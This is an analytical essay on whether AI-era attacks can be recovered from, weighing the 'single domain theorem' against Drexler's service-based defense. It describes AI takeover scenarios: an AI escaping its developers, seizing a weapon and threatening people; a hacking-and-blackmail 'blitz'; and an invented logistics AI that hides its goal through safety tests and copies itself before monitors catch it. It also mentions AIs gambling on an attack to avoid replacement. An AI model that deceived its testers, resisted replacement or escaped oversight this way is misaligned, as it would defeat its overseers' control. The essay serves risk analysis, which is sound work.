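# Recoverable and Irreversible Attacks in AI Offense and Defense

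## What the argument claims and what "irreversible" means

Some attacks do damage that the victims can repair, while others cause permanent losses. The difference matters in debates about artificial intelligence because AI systems can help people break into computers or design pathogens, and can also help people patch software and spot outbreaks. No defense will work every time, and how much a failure matters depends on whether the defenders get another chance.

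In one hypothetical case, a criminal gang enters a shipping company's network through an unpatched server and runs ransomware, software that encrypts files until the owner pays for the key. The staff wipe the machines, restore the previous night's backups and patch the server, and the company loses a week of business. In another, a group uses AI to help design a contagious virus, and a supplier of genetic material fills an order from the group that it should have refused. The group releases the virus, and travelers carry it to other countries before hospitals notice. The supplier improves its screening the next month, but that doesn't help the people who are already sick.

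Each defense let one attack through, so they did equally badly if we only count failures. But the attack on the company caused a week of costly disruption, while the virus may kill millions of people. In the most extreme scenarios, the virus could leave too few people, or too little organization, for society to rebuild.

The one-gap argument is that a defender must stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists it among nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, alongside nine that defenders do. One of the arguments for defenders is nearly the reverse: an intruder may have to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then a system that monitors for odd behavior, and a mistake at any layer can end the campaign. The two arguments are compatible because an attacker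 needs only one successful campaign out of many, but that campaign has to get past every layer it meets.

Lohn also gives reasons to discount the one-gap argument a little. A failed attempt does almost no harm to the attacker unless it reveals the attacker's tools to defenders, which makes the next attempt harder. Intruders who want to stay inside a network may have to succeed again each time they are thrown out. A defender who only has to protect something until a crisis passes can win by delaying the attacker. The bigger problem is the meaning of "success". Attackers succeed when they achieve their own goals, and a gang that collects a ransom has done so without destroying the company that paid. Whether the defender must stop every attack depends on what a successful attack does to the defender.

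The argument poses the greatest problem for service-based defense, a plan for living with powerful AI in which many AI systems each do a bounded task, such as patching software or detecting outbreaks, and no autonomous agent runs the whole. Some of the fear in this debate concerns a rogue agent, an AI system that pursues its own goals against the people responsible for it, and some concerns people who misuse obedient systems. One answer would be to put a single very capable AI agent in charge of protection. With service-based defense, nobody has to trust one agent with everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, similarly described advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of one mind with aims. But separate services leave gaps between them, and an attacker will probably find one eventually.

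People often try to settle how worrying that is by looking at the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed in a given conflict with what a defender must spend to stop it. The phrase comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to judge how likely states were to fight. A rule of thumb in that field says that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Lohn found that the phrase has several other meanings, including the damage attackers do, the leverage a threat gives, and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords, and he doubted that a single definition is feasible or desirable. Even for spending, the plainest meaning, he cites cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million.

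Whatever the right number is, it doesn't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. Defenders in one field might have a comfortable advantage and still be ruined by a single loss. In another field, attackers might succeed every week with few resources, but their victims might recover by reinstalling their software.

### Three senses of the word

Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) calls the idea of irreversibility poorly defined and points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. His later article *Irreversibility* (2010) extends the criticism to public health and medicine. A definition that covers every loss can't separate irreversible attacks from recoverable ones. Three narrower definitions are more useful, but it is easy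 to switch between them without noticing.

A loss is unrestorable when nobody can bring back the particular thing that was lost. Death is the clearest example, and the disclosure of a secret is another. After a theft, a hospital can recover its patient records from a backup, but it cannot make the thief forget what they read. Nor can a company undo the loss of control over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever copies the weights has the model. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) also counts as irreversible those losses that people can only partly remedy.

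Some damage can be reversed, but only with far more money or effort than prevention would have taken. Rules tend to group it with damage that can't be reversed at all. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider, among other factors, whether damage is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The two kinds of damage call for different defenses. A repair fund makes sense where reversal is merely difficult.

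A permanent end state concerns a whole society, which arrives in a condition from which it cannot return. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name three such endpoints:

- Extinction, meaning that no living humans remain.
- Irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but have lost for good the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but have lost real influence over where civilization goes, along with every realistic means of getting it back.

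The standard for calling an attack irreversible is high. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies, and a collapse that lasts for centuries still counts as recoverable if a way to recover remains.

The one-gap argument holds only if one successful attack can permanently end the sequence, leaving the defender no later round in which to do better. Only then must the defender literally stop every attack, and even a small per-attempt failure rate, the probability that one attack gets through all defenses, becomes alarming if attackers can keep trying. A loss that can't be restored doesn't by itself meet this condition. No police force stops every murder, yet few people conclude that policing is pointless, since the aim is to keep the number low. Damage that is possible but hard to reverse doesn't meet it either, though it is a reason to favor prevention, which stops an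 attack from being possible or from succeeding, over response, which detects, contains and repairs it afterward. How far to favor prevention depends on the resources each requires.

Which sense of "irreversible" applies depends on scale and time. A population can regrow after losing a tenth of its members, though the dead do not return. If such losses continue, then somewhere between losing a tenth and losing everyone, the population can no longer recover. Similarly, a company hit by ransomware can usually pay for repairs. If the same ransomware hit every power utility on a continent on the same night, repairs would be much harder because the firms that would help with them would have no electricity either.

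The size of a harm is separate from its permanence, since a small loss can last forever and a society can recover from an enormous one. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Whether a harm counts as irreversible also depends on how long recovery takes. A lost species is probably lost for good, whereas some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which Sunstein treats as irreversible "at least for all practical purposes". Shorter delays matter too, because a reversible loss can cause irreversible ones. Engineers could fully repair a power grid after an hour or after a year, but a year-long blackout would kill people for lack of clean water and medicine.

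A recoverable domain is one in which a successful attack causes losses that society can absorb and repair. An irreversible domain is one in which a successful attack can cause a loss that no later effort can repair. The loss has to be one that society as a whole cannot recover from, because otherwise every field in which anyone dies would count. A domain is irreversible if such a loss is possible, even if none has happened yet. Lohn reports that many people regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, but warns against extrapolating. The malware NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses, and the most capable attackers may have held back during a period of relative peace. Computer intrusion therefore looks mostly recoverable, though rare cases might not be. Those cases matter because the strongest objection to service-based defense is that a single irreversible domain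 is enough to defeat it, however well defense works in the others.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki keep apart two probabilities that are easy to run together: that a catastrophe happens, and that it ends in a permanent endpoint. Write p for the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Write Q for the probability that, given the catastrophe, society avoids all three endpoints. A further term, s, covers permanent endpoints that arrive with no such catastrophe, for example through a gradual handover of decisions to machines that nobody can later revoke. Then:

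probability of permanent loss = p × (1 − Q) + s

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. It is useful because it requires anyone who makes a claim about permanent loss to state both halves.

An invented example with s at zero shows why that matters. Suppose a huge cyberattack on infrastructure has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and society would recover 99% of the time. The chance of permanent loss is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. An engineered pandemic has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but society would recover half the time, so the chance of permanent loss is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. The pandemic is one-tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe but five times as likely to cause permanent loss. If the figures cover one year, 0.1% and 0.5% are hazard rates, meaning the probability per year of an irreversible loss given that none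 has occurred yet.

Raising the chance of recovery from the pandemic from 50% to 60% would cut its share of permanent loss from 0.5% to 0.4%, the same reduction as eliminating the cyberattack entirely. But the ranking is fragile. If society would recover from the cyberattack 95% of the time instead of 99%, the two dangers would tie, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 95% from 99% for an unprecedented event. The formula also leaves out all harm short of permanent loss. The cyberattack in this example is ten times as likely to ruin a great many lives, and a society that recovers will still have lost people.

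Q can be misleading on its own. If the two dangers never strike at once, the combined chance of catastrophe is 11% and the combined chance of permanent loss is 0.6%, so society recovers from about 94.5% of catastrophes. Eliminating the cyberattack makes the world safer but lowers the recovery rate to 50%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a measure that prevents mainly recoverable catastrophes makes the remaining ones look worse on average.

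They are equally strict about evidence of permanence. A society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. To call the loss permanent, someone has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. In any domain, that explanation has to address four questions.

### Four questions to ask of any domain

Attacks differ in whether their harm spreads by itself. Ransomware at a shipping company stays there unless its makers built it as a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, as with WannaCry and NotPetya. A contagious virus spreads without being designed to. Two numbers describe the pace of spread. The doubling time is how long the number of infected people or machines takes to double, and the reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. When harm spreads by itself,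 one successful attack can lead to thousands of infections with no further work by the attacker, and defenders have to respond faster than it spreads. Damage can also spread through services that depend on each other. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics keep food and health care going, so a failure in one can pass to the next unless spare capacity or an alternative supplier stops it.

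Whether an attack is reversible often depends on whether anyone can restore the function of what was destroyed, even if the thing itself is gone. A company cannot make a stolen password secret again, but it can change the password, which ends the loss. It cannot give customers new medical histories if those are stolen. The people who die in a pandemic cannot be brought back, though survivors may be able to take over their work, to an extent that depends on how many are left and what they know.

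Repair also takes recovery capacity: the people, spare parts, records, institutions and trust needed to restore what an attack destroyed. Lohn gives backups, manual modes of operation and paper ballots as examples of how defenders can limit damage in advance, but these work only if they survive the attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure slows repair crews and the slow repairs prolong the communications failure. A society in that position may have all the equipment and expertise it needs but be unable to get them to the right place. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that several safeguards can fail together if they all rely on the same network, so knowing what each safeguard depends on is more useful than knowing how many there are. Recovery capacity can also shrink before an attack. Lohn's example is the autonomous vehicle without a steering wheel, which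 nobody can switch to manual, and he expects that people may lose the skill to run other systems by hand as AI takes them over.

The last question is whether the attacker can block restoration. A virus cannot plan, so once the police have caught the people who released it, nobody is deliberately undoing the doctors' work. A ransomware gang that deletes the backups has blocked the easy repair. A rogue agent with copies running on machines that nobody has identified might undo repairs as fast as engineers make them. People who have seized a government can block restoration more effectively, because they control the courts, police and elections that others would use to remove them. Using that power to remove the means of taking it back is called entrenchment. Once entrenchment begins, delay helps the attacker, since each month in power can make it easier to stay there.

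## The case that one unrecoverable loss is enough

One objection to service-based defense is that a single irreversible domain is enough to defeat it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) proposed this as a "single domain theorem": if attackers can beat defenders in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. They asked more broadly whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could stop a hostile AI capable of seizing control of the world, and judged the overall balance uncertain.

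In one example, an AI escapes from the computers its developers are training it on, convinces someone to copy it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. If those few steps were enough to cause an unrecoverable loss, excellent defenses against pandemics or disinformation wouldn't help.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

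1. Attackers can choose among several domains, such as biology, computer networks and the manipulation of people.
2. In at least one domain, a successful attack is enough by itself for takeover, or for another permanent loss such as extinction.
3. In that same domain, some attacker will sooner or later get past every safeguard.
4. No safeguard elsewhere stops the attack or reverses its result.

If all four premises are true, the defense fails however well it works in other domains. The logic is sound and nearly trivial. The hard part is finding a real domain in which attackers will get through and a single success is enough to cause an unrecoverable loss.

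### Why more layers don't answer it

The usual remedy for imperfect safeguards is to stack them. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model because every slice has holes, but the holes rarely line up, so several mediocre safeguards can add up to a good defense. otto.barten and Martin recommend this approach, but they offer the theorem as the case in which it fails.

Layers of defense work because attackers have to get past every one, but attackers can choose which domain to attack. Excellent network security at a power company won't slow down a group that is ordering DNA for a virus. Defenders therefore need at least one layer to hold in every domain where a loss would be permanent.

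More layers of defense do help in biology, the weak domain, and supporters of layered defense may be right that it only needs more of them. But that means denying that attackers will get through there, and someone has to justify that claim separately for each domain.

Some safeguards also protect against many kinds of attack at once. If developers test a model for hidden goals before release, or monitor how much computing power it uses afterward, they might stop a rogue agent whichever domain it meant to attack. Tests for hidden goals do less against people who misuse an obedient AI, because the harmful goals are theirs.

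### Defenders who have to obey the law

otto.barten and Martin think attackers may have a large advantage because they can break the law. A hostile AI could spread to any server it can hack, and it could steal money to hire people. A defensive AI's owners are liable for what it does, so they can't let it do the same.

They consider five legal forms that a defensive AI might take. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few options outside them. A police force can go further, but only on its own territory and only after someone has broken a law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but normally can't act against its own citizens. A security service can work in secret, though discovery might also lead to escalation. An AI that takes over the functions of a state could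 do anything the constitution allows, but it might need a democratic mandate of its own, and nobody knows whether voters would accept it.

Governments could loosen the rules, but otto.barten and Martin expect that looser rules would be hard to pass and might themselves threaten citizens. They also expect a public backlash against any AI that operates outside the law, with a stronger backlash against more powerful AIs. So people would have the most reason to fear a defender with enough freedom to guard every domain. Law-abiding defenders have some advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Nobody has worked out which side gains more overall.

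Steven Byrnes took up the same problem in a 2022 post, *What Does It Take to Defend the World Against Out-of-Control AGIs?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's work, recommended the post for its discussion of how to defend nuclear weapons, which he considers the biggest risk. Attackers who can get control of existing warheads don't have to invent or build anything. Governments own the warheads and may refuse to let a defensive AI near them, so a lack of trust limits defenders here as much as law does.

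### When destruction becomes cheap

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect that a decisive domain will appear even if none exists yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented.

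Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but that is a lucky fact about physics. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but the few who would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

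Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilization, even if doing so greatly harmed them, the "apocalyptic residual".

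Weapons that are hard to make can still be black balls if each one does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device in a year, terrorism would get much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make, in the same time, a pathogen that would kill billions of people when released at one place, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The one-gap argument applies to the pathogen because one successful release is enough. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

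Reducing the number of people willing to cause mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help little. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk from a technology that gives individuals this power by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely: one user might be able to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain over a similarly wide range. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. This makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old and new numbers of willing attackers, an interval that covers 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six. If one attacker is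 enough, preventing devastation requires that there be no willing attackers left.

Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, and secrecy fails once someone else rediscovers the secret. Bostrom argues that the general solution would combine global governance with policing good enough to stop almost any small group before it acts. He describes a system in which everyone wears a camera that AI monitors around the clock. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't recommend it on balance. Such a system could keep a despot in power, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which would also be a permanent loss.

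Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He counts as "devastation" the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than twice the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu together, but a society might still recover from it. To support the single domain theorem, the hypothesis has to hold in his stricter version, which covers only extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Someone could accept everything he writes about cheap weapons and still doubt that any of them would cause either.

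### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with a different attacker, a superintelligence, which is an AI far more capable than people. According to the summary in *IABIED Book Review*, they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building one in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction, partly because the engineers would get no second try.

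Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before an AI could defeat humanity and a time after. Before that point, developers can watch a system misbehave and correct it, but afterward the first serious mistake may leave no chance for correction. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasted learning from your failures with a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing a co-worker named Bob, a candidate for dictator of the country, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, but that tells you little about what he would do with an army.

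Defenders' main consolation after a loss is that they can learn from it. Someone can study a ransomware attack or a failure of DNA screening and do better next time, but nobody would be able to use the lesson after extinction or a permanent takeover.

One alignment researcher objected that a real Bob would get the job through a long series of promotions. AI systems would work as interns, then junior staff, then managers, and would have to hide their intentions perfectly at each stage while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects many failures of increasing size, so if humanity lost, it would have missed many chances first.

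Defenders of the book answered that a company under commercial pressure tends to patch the visible symptom and keep going, which leaves misbehavior that is harder to detect. Even a monitoring system that has improved after every failure gets its first real test when an AI can take over.

The argument shows that nobody can rehearse the final test, but not that the test will go badly. As another skeptic remarked, a machine built in one country usually works in another. The two sides mainly disagree about how different the world is after the change, and at least one defender of the book has attributed this to a brute difference in intuition. The argument is also much stronger for a rogue agent than for a pandemic, since the survivors of a pandemic can learn a great deal from it.

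### Which domains would be enough?

otto.barten and Martin treat a takeover as a state of affairs that people can no longer stop, so takeovers are irreversible by definition. To call a domain "sufficient for takeover" is therefore to claim most of what the argument is supposed to prove. They suggest that the important domains might include long-term planning, manipulation, hacking and the creation of new technology. But these are abilities of an attacker, not fields that somebody defends, and they say it is unclear how strong an attacker's abilities would have to be. The one example they call plausible is making an incredibly deadly bioweapon.

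They also estimate who has the advantage in each field today, but call these estimates speculative. An advantage in a field is not a decisive victory there, and in each field the attacker still has a further step to take.

| Field | Who has the advantage today, as otto.barten and Martin estimate it | What a successful attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | So much death or disorder that survivors could never rebuild, or a credible threat to repeat the attack |
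| Computer networks | Attackers, moderately | A way to cause lasting physical harm, or to keep control once people disconnect machines |
| Persuasion of large populations | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Power that lasts after people change their minds |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear, depends on the context | A target with access to something dangerous |
| Physical attack | Depends on the context | Enough weapons to defeat organized armies |

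A biological attack comes closest to causing an unrecoverable loss on its own, because a pathogen could cause extinction without anyone holding power afterward. But humanity might recover even from billions of deaths. Hacking looks more like the start of a campaign. otto.barten and Martin sketch a "blitz" in which an AI attacks power, finance and communications and blackmails people, aiming to cause enough chaos that it can survive, gather resources and get people to build robots for it. Such a plan could work, but not through hacking alone.

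Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. They would not need one brilliant attack. If this is right, the danger comes from scale across the whole economy, and looking for a single weak domain would miss it.

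Nobody has shown that any domain meets the standard. A critic who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare wrote that it leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. It may be impossible to show this, since nobody can run the experiment. That is a reason to treat the claim as a serious possibility, especially for biology, but not as an established result.

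### What the argument takes for granted

Attackers have to find the gap, and Bostrom's story about the homemade nuclear bomb explains why he expects them to. If a government closed every physics department to keep the method secret, clever people would start guessing why, and sooner or later someone would leak the method or rediscover it abroad. He notes that if many actors each have some independent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty as their number grows. This depends on the chances being independent, because a thousand groups that all lack the same laboratory skill may do no better than one.

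Even a temporary gap between offense and defense could be enough to cause an unrecoverable loss. Asteroid defense is possible in principle, but nobody could have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. New weapons could likewise arrive faster than the defenses against them.

The argument also requires that attackers lose little by failing, or at least that they try many times. A ransomware gang loses little when an attack fails, but a team making a pathogen spends a year on it and risks arrest throughout. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both wanted weapons of this kind, and neither came close to devastating civilization. A rogue agent that tried and failed would reveal itself, and people might shut down every copy they could find. otto.barten and Martin still think some systems would gamble early, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months has little to lose,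 and it might also overestimate its chances. That would mean more attempts, but by weaker attackers, and each failure would warn people of the danger.

The premise most open to dispute is that each domain gives the attacker an independent route. In the example with the weapon of mass destruction, the AI has to escape, win over a person and then gain control of the weapon, so defenders can stop the attack by preventing any one of these steps. This objection extends Lohn's point about layered computer defenses to the whole operation.

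otto.barten and Martin give an invented example of such a failure. A logistics AI named LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests while secretly aiming to maximize its own control over the network. It copies itself into other systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. Security monitors notice unusual encrypted traffic. Separate monitors notice that it is using far more computing power for copying itself than its job requires. Analysts, with help from other AI systems, connect the two warnings, and the operators isolate the servers before it can go further. The story isn't evidence that real monitors would work so well. What it does show is how spreading through a network gives defenders several chances, even after the first safeguard has failed.

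This reply is stronger the longer an operation takes and the more suspicious it looks. Bostrom asks of any dangerous technology how long it takes to use, whether anyone can observe the preparations, and whether observers can tell them apart from behavior that nobody wants to ban. Making a pathogen involves many steps, but several of them look like ordinary laboratory work. An operation made up entirely of legal steps would give the police no grounds to intervene. If one person could do everything in an afternoon with common materials, there would be hardly any stages to interrupt.

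### What would change their minds

Critics have long complained that no evidence could count against the more extreme claims. The company Mechanize made this complaint in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The complaint is partly fair when applied to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their central prediction is of an event that nobody could observe and then report.

Their earlier premises are easier to test. When the alignment researcher asked what results from current systems would matter, one person who shares the book's worry named two. Models could almost never fail safety tests they are capable of passing, or researchers could fully understand the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. He said this probably wouldn't change his overall view, though it would make him think the world much saner. Another participant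 warned against the first test, because researchers who lower a failure rate may have only hidden the problem.

Evidence on the single domain theorem would have to come from particular fields. otto.barten and Martin name several things that could settle their estimates, including whether defenders can detect new pathogens faster than attackers can create them, and whether programmers can prove large amounts of software free of exploitable flaws. Evidence of defensive success in biology would matter most, since biology is their best candidate for a decisive domain. Bostrom has a matching criterion, that a vulnerability closes when stopping the technology from doing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether preparation can achieve that for engineered pandemics.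 Herd expects defenses like those Buterin proposes to gain months or years against AGI, but not to hold against an AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level.

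## The case that well-resourced defense can absorb failures

Drexler, who described advanced AI as a large collection of services, thinks people could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values, as long as the world prepared first. That looks like an answer to the single domain theorem, but it gives little support to the view that society can tolerate an occasional successful attack. Section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence* is about making successful attacks all but impossible, and it doesn't discuss surviving them.

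Companies already automate parts of AI research, and Drexler thinks this could continue until AI services do every kind of task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. People might then have superintelligent tools before anyone builds a general-purpose superintelligent agent. With no hostile agent to interfere during that interval, defenders could build security systems too strong for later agents to overcome. Drexler calls this unopposed preparation.

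Bostrom used the term "superpowers" for AI abilities in fields such as hacking and strategy that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler points out that whether an ability is a superpower depends on what everyone else can do. An AI that could conquer an unprepared world might be unremarkable in one where banks and police forces had tools of the same quality.

### Drexler's four steps

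Preparation begins with a design contest in which a red team of AI systems invents attacks and a blue team designs defenses against them. Drexler would run the contest in simulations that err in the attackers' favor, but would give the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they want. If ten interceptors for each attacking drone aren't enough, the blue team can try a thousand. The teams would continue until they had explored, at least as designs, nearly every technology that anyone could build. By then they should know what it takes to block attacks with an "ample margin of safety".

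Next, defenders build the winning designs and deploy them before the threat exists, with more equipment and computing power than they should need. Deploying early addresses the temporary gap between a new weapon and its countermeasure.

Drexler wants surveillance of physical things to provide enough information to put an upper limit on the harm that any untrustworthy actor could do. The police wouldn't need to know what a rogue agent was thinking if they knew that it had no access to a laboratory or a missile. He wants these limits to be reliable but not excessively cautious, because underestimating the threat could leave security forces unprepared and overestimating it could lead them to raid harmless sites.

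The last step is to use ample resources to "forestall" the threats the watchers find. Crude methods might involve drastic interventions or tight restrictions on the materials people can own. Drexler presumes better-designed methods could be milder.

Limits on physical resources should work best against attacks that need a lot of them, such as those that require enriching uranium. Making a pathogen takes much less, so monitoring for biological attacks would have to involve far closer scrutiny of innocent people. Drexler doesn't discuss particular weapons. He calls his account an abstract sketch of an objective and says it raises more questions than he can explore.

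Drexler's margin of safety is like a bridge's. Engineers design a bridge to carry several times the expected load so that it stays up even if the traffic forecast was wrong or some of the steel was bad. Drexler's defenses could likewise tolerate a broken sensor, or a patching service that misses a flaw, because other defenses would cover for it. But they couldn't tolerate a successful takeover, just as a bridge's safety margin doesn't make an occasional collapse acceptable.

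People who say that a defense can absorb failures may mean only that it can survive the loss of some of its parts, which spare capacity and extra layers can make possible. Whether a society survives an attack that gets through every layer depends on the kind of attack and the society's capacity to recover, and a bigger security budget may change neither.

### Would defenders get the time?

Drexler's plan depends on having time to build defenses before anyone builds a dangerous agent, and it isn't obvious that there would be enough. Once AI services are good enough to design strong defenses, they are probably good enough to help somebody design an agent. One early reader asked why nobody would do that immediately, perhaps by connecting several services. Drexler usually answers that agents offer little that services don't, so there is little reason to build them. That may be true for a company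 that wants a cure for cancer, but it is less convincing for a group that hopes to seize power before the defenses are ready. Drexler himself lists dangerous agents and help for bad actors among the risks of AI services.

In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a mostly sympathetic review, Peter McCluskey argued that one of the weakest parts of the analysis is a related assumption, that relatively responsible organizations will develop powerful services well before anyone else has AI of equal strength. If human-level AI needed very expensive hardware, the first developers would probably be large, cautious institutions. But Drexler estimated that existing supercomputers had about as much raw processing power as a human brain, which suggests that smaller groups might also be able to develop it. McCluskey worried that a poorly funded startup would be more tempted than such institutions to gamble on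 an agent. He was around 50% confident that AI services plus a normal degree of vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. That estimate covers the whole approach, not just Section 32, but it is far from an ample margin of safety.

Another worry is that one responsible-looking state gets too far ahead. Drexler has argued that a would-be conqueror would hold back because rivals with equally good AI could stop it. But if the United States invented much better hardware for running neural networks and classified it, rivals could steal the software and still have nothing to run it on, so they couldn't deter an American attempt at domination. Even equal powers might be tempted to try it if their AI services advised each of them that whoever moved first would win.

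Drexler grants much of this. He writes that automated AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next, which could give the leader a decisive advantage in shaping the world. His security plan makes such a gap more worrying, because whoever ran the surveillance and enforcement would have enormous power over everyone else. He wants these services to be impartial and hopes that powerful actors will see enough common interest to agree on them, but he doesn't explain how to bring this about.

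In a 2023 retrospective, after large language models had changed the field, Drexler thought his services model still fit reality quite well, since companies were adapting general models to specific tasks. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. If so, defenders would have less time to prepare. He skipped several sections, including Section 32, that he considered outside the retrospective's focus or too broad and forward-looking, so he didn't say how having less time would affect the plan.

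### Planning for attacks that succeed

Other writers expect some attacks to succeed and plan for them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with time to adapt. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because that creates single points of failure. In one of their examples, a model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so the main defenses have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters. Some thieves will still get past the filters and their victims will lose money, but the companies that run the filters will then update them.

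In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues consider how society can respond once a dangerous capability has spread. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. The paper applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, and presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and release. Of the three responses, only remedies require anyone to tolerate a successful attack. Where no remedy exists, society must rely entirely on avoidance and defense, which brings the paper's position close to Drexler's.

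Lohn collected the arguments that defense has the advantage in computer conflict, without defending them or weighing them against the arguments for attackers. One is that defense can be resilient. Defenders can keep backups and paper ballots, and they can deliberately leave some systems unconnected. Connecting the nuclear arsenal to the open internet would be convenient, and letting air traffic controllers fly an unresponsive airliner by remote control would be useful, but nobody allows either because a cyberattack could do too much damage. Defenders can thereby limit the damage an attacker could do. Lohn adds that AI might help them find dangerous connections that people would overlook.

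The case for tolerating failures is strongest when a defender has capped the damage, since the defender can then survive occasional losses. But the cap comes from prevention. The remaining failures are bearable because someone decided in advance that one kind of attack must never be possible.

Attackers must also get through every layer of defense, and Lohn adds that the layers can slow intruders until someone notices them. Software could delay a large file transfer or disk encryption until a person approves it, but this would reduce productivity somewhat. Layers aren't always available, though. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read other users' private information from servers that had to be open to the public, so there were few other barriers.

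Defenders can also run larger AI models than intruders can. An intruder inside someone else's network must either run a small model on the victim's machines or send data out and risk detection. How much the defender's extra capability helps depends on how far the weaknesses each side finds overlap. In a thought experiment by Lohn, a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. If each draws at random from a huge pool, one of the attacker's thousand may be missing from the defender's million, and the attacker gets in. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one can find, the attacker has no weakness left to exploit.

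Drexler assumes that the strong system will find every weakness a weaker one could find, so he wants the red team to explore nearly every possible technology before anyone relies on the defenses. If finding weaknesses is more a matter of chance, a defender can spend a thousand times as much as the attacker and still lose occasionally. Whether the defender can absorb those losses then depends on how much damage a single one does.

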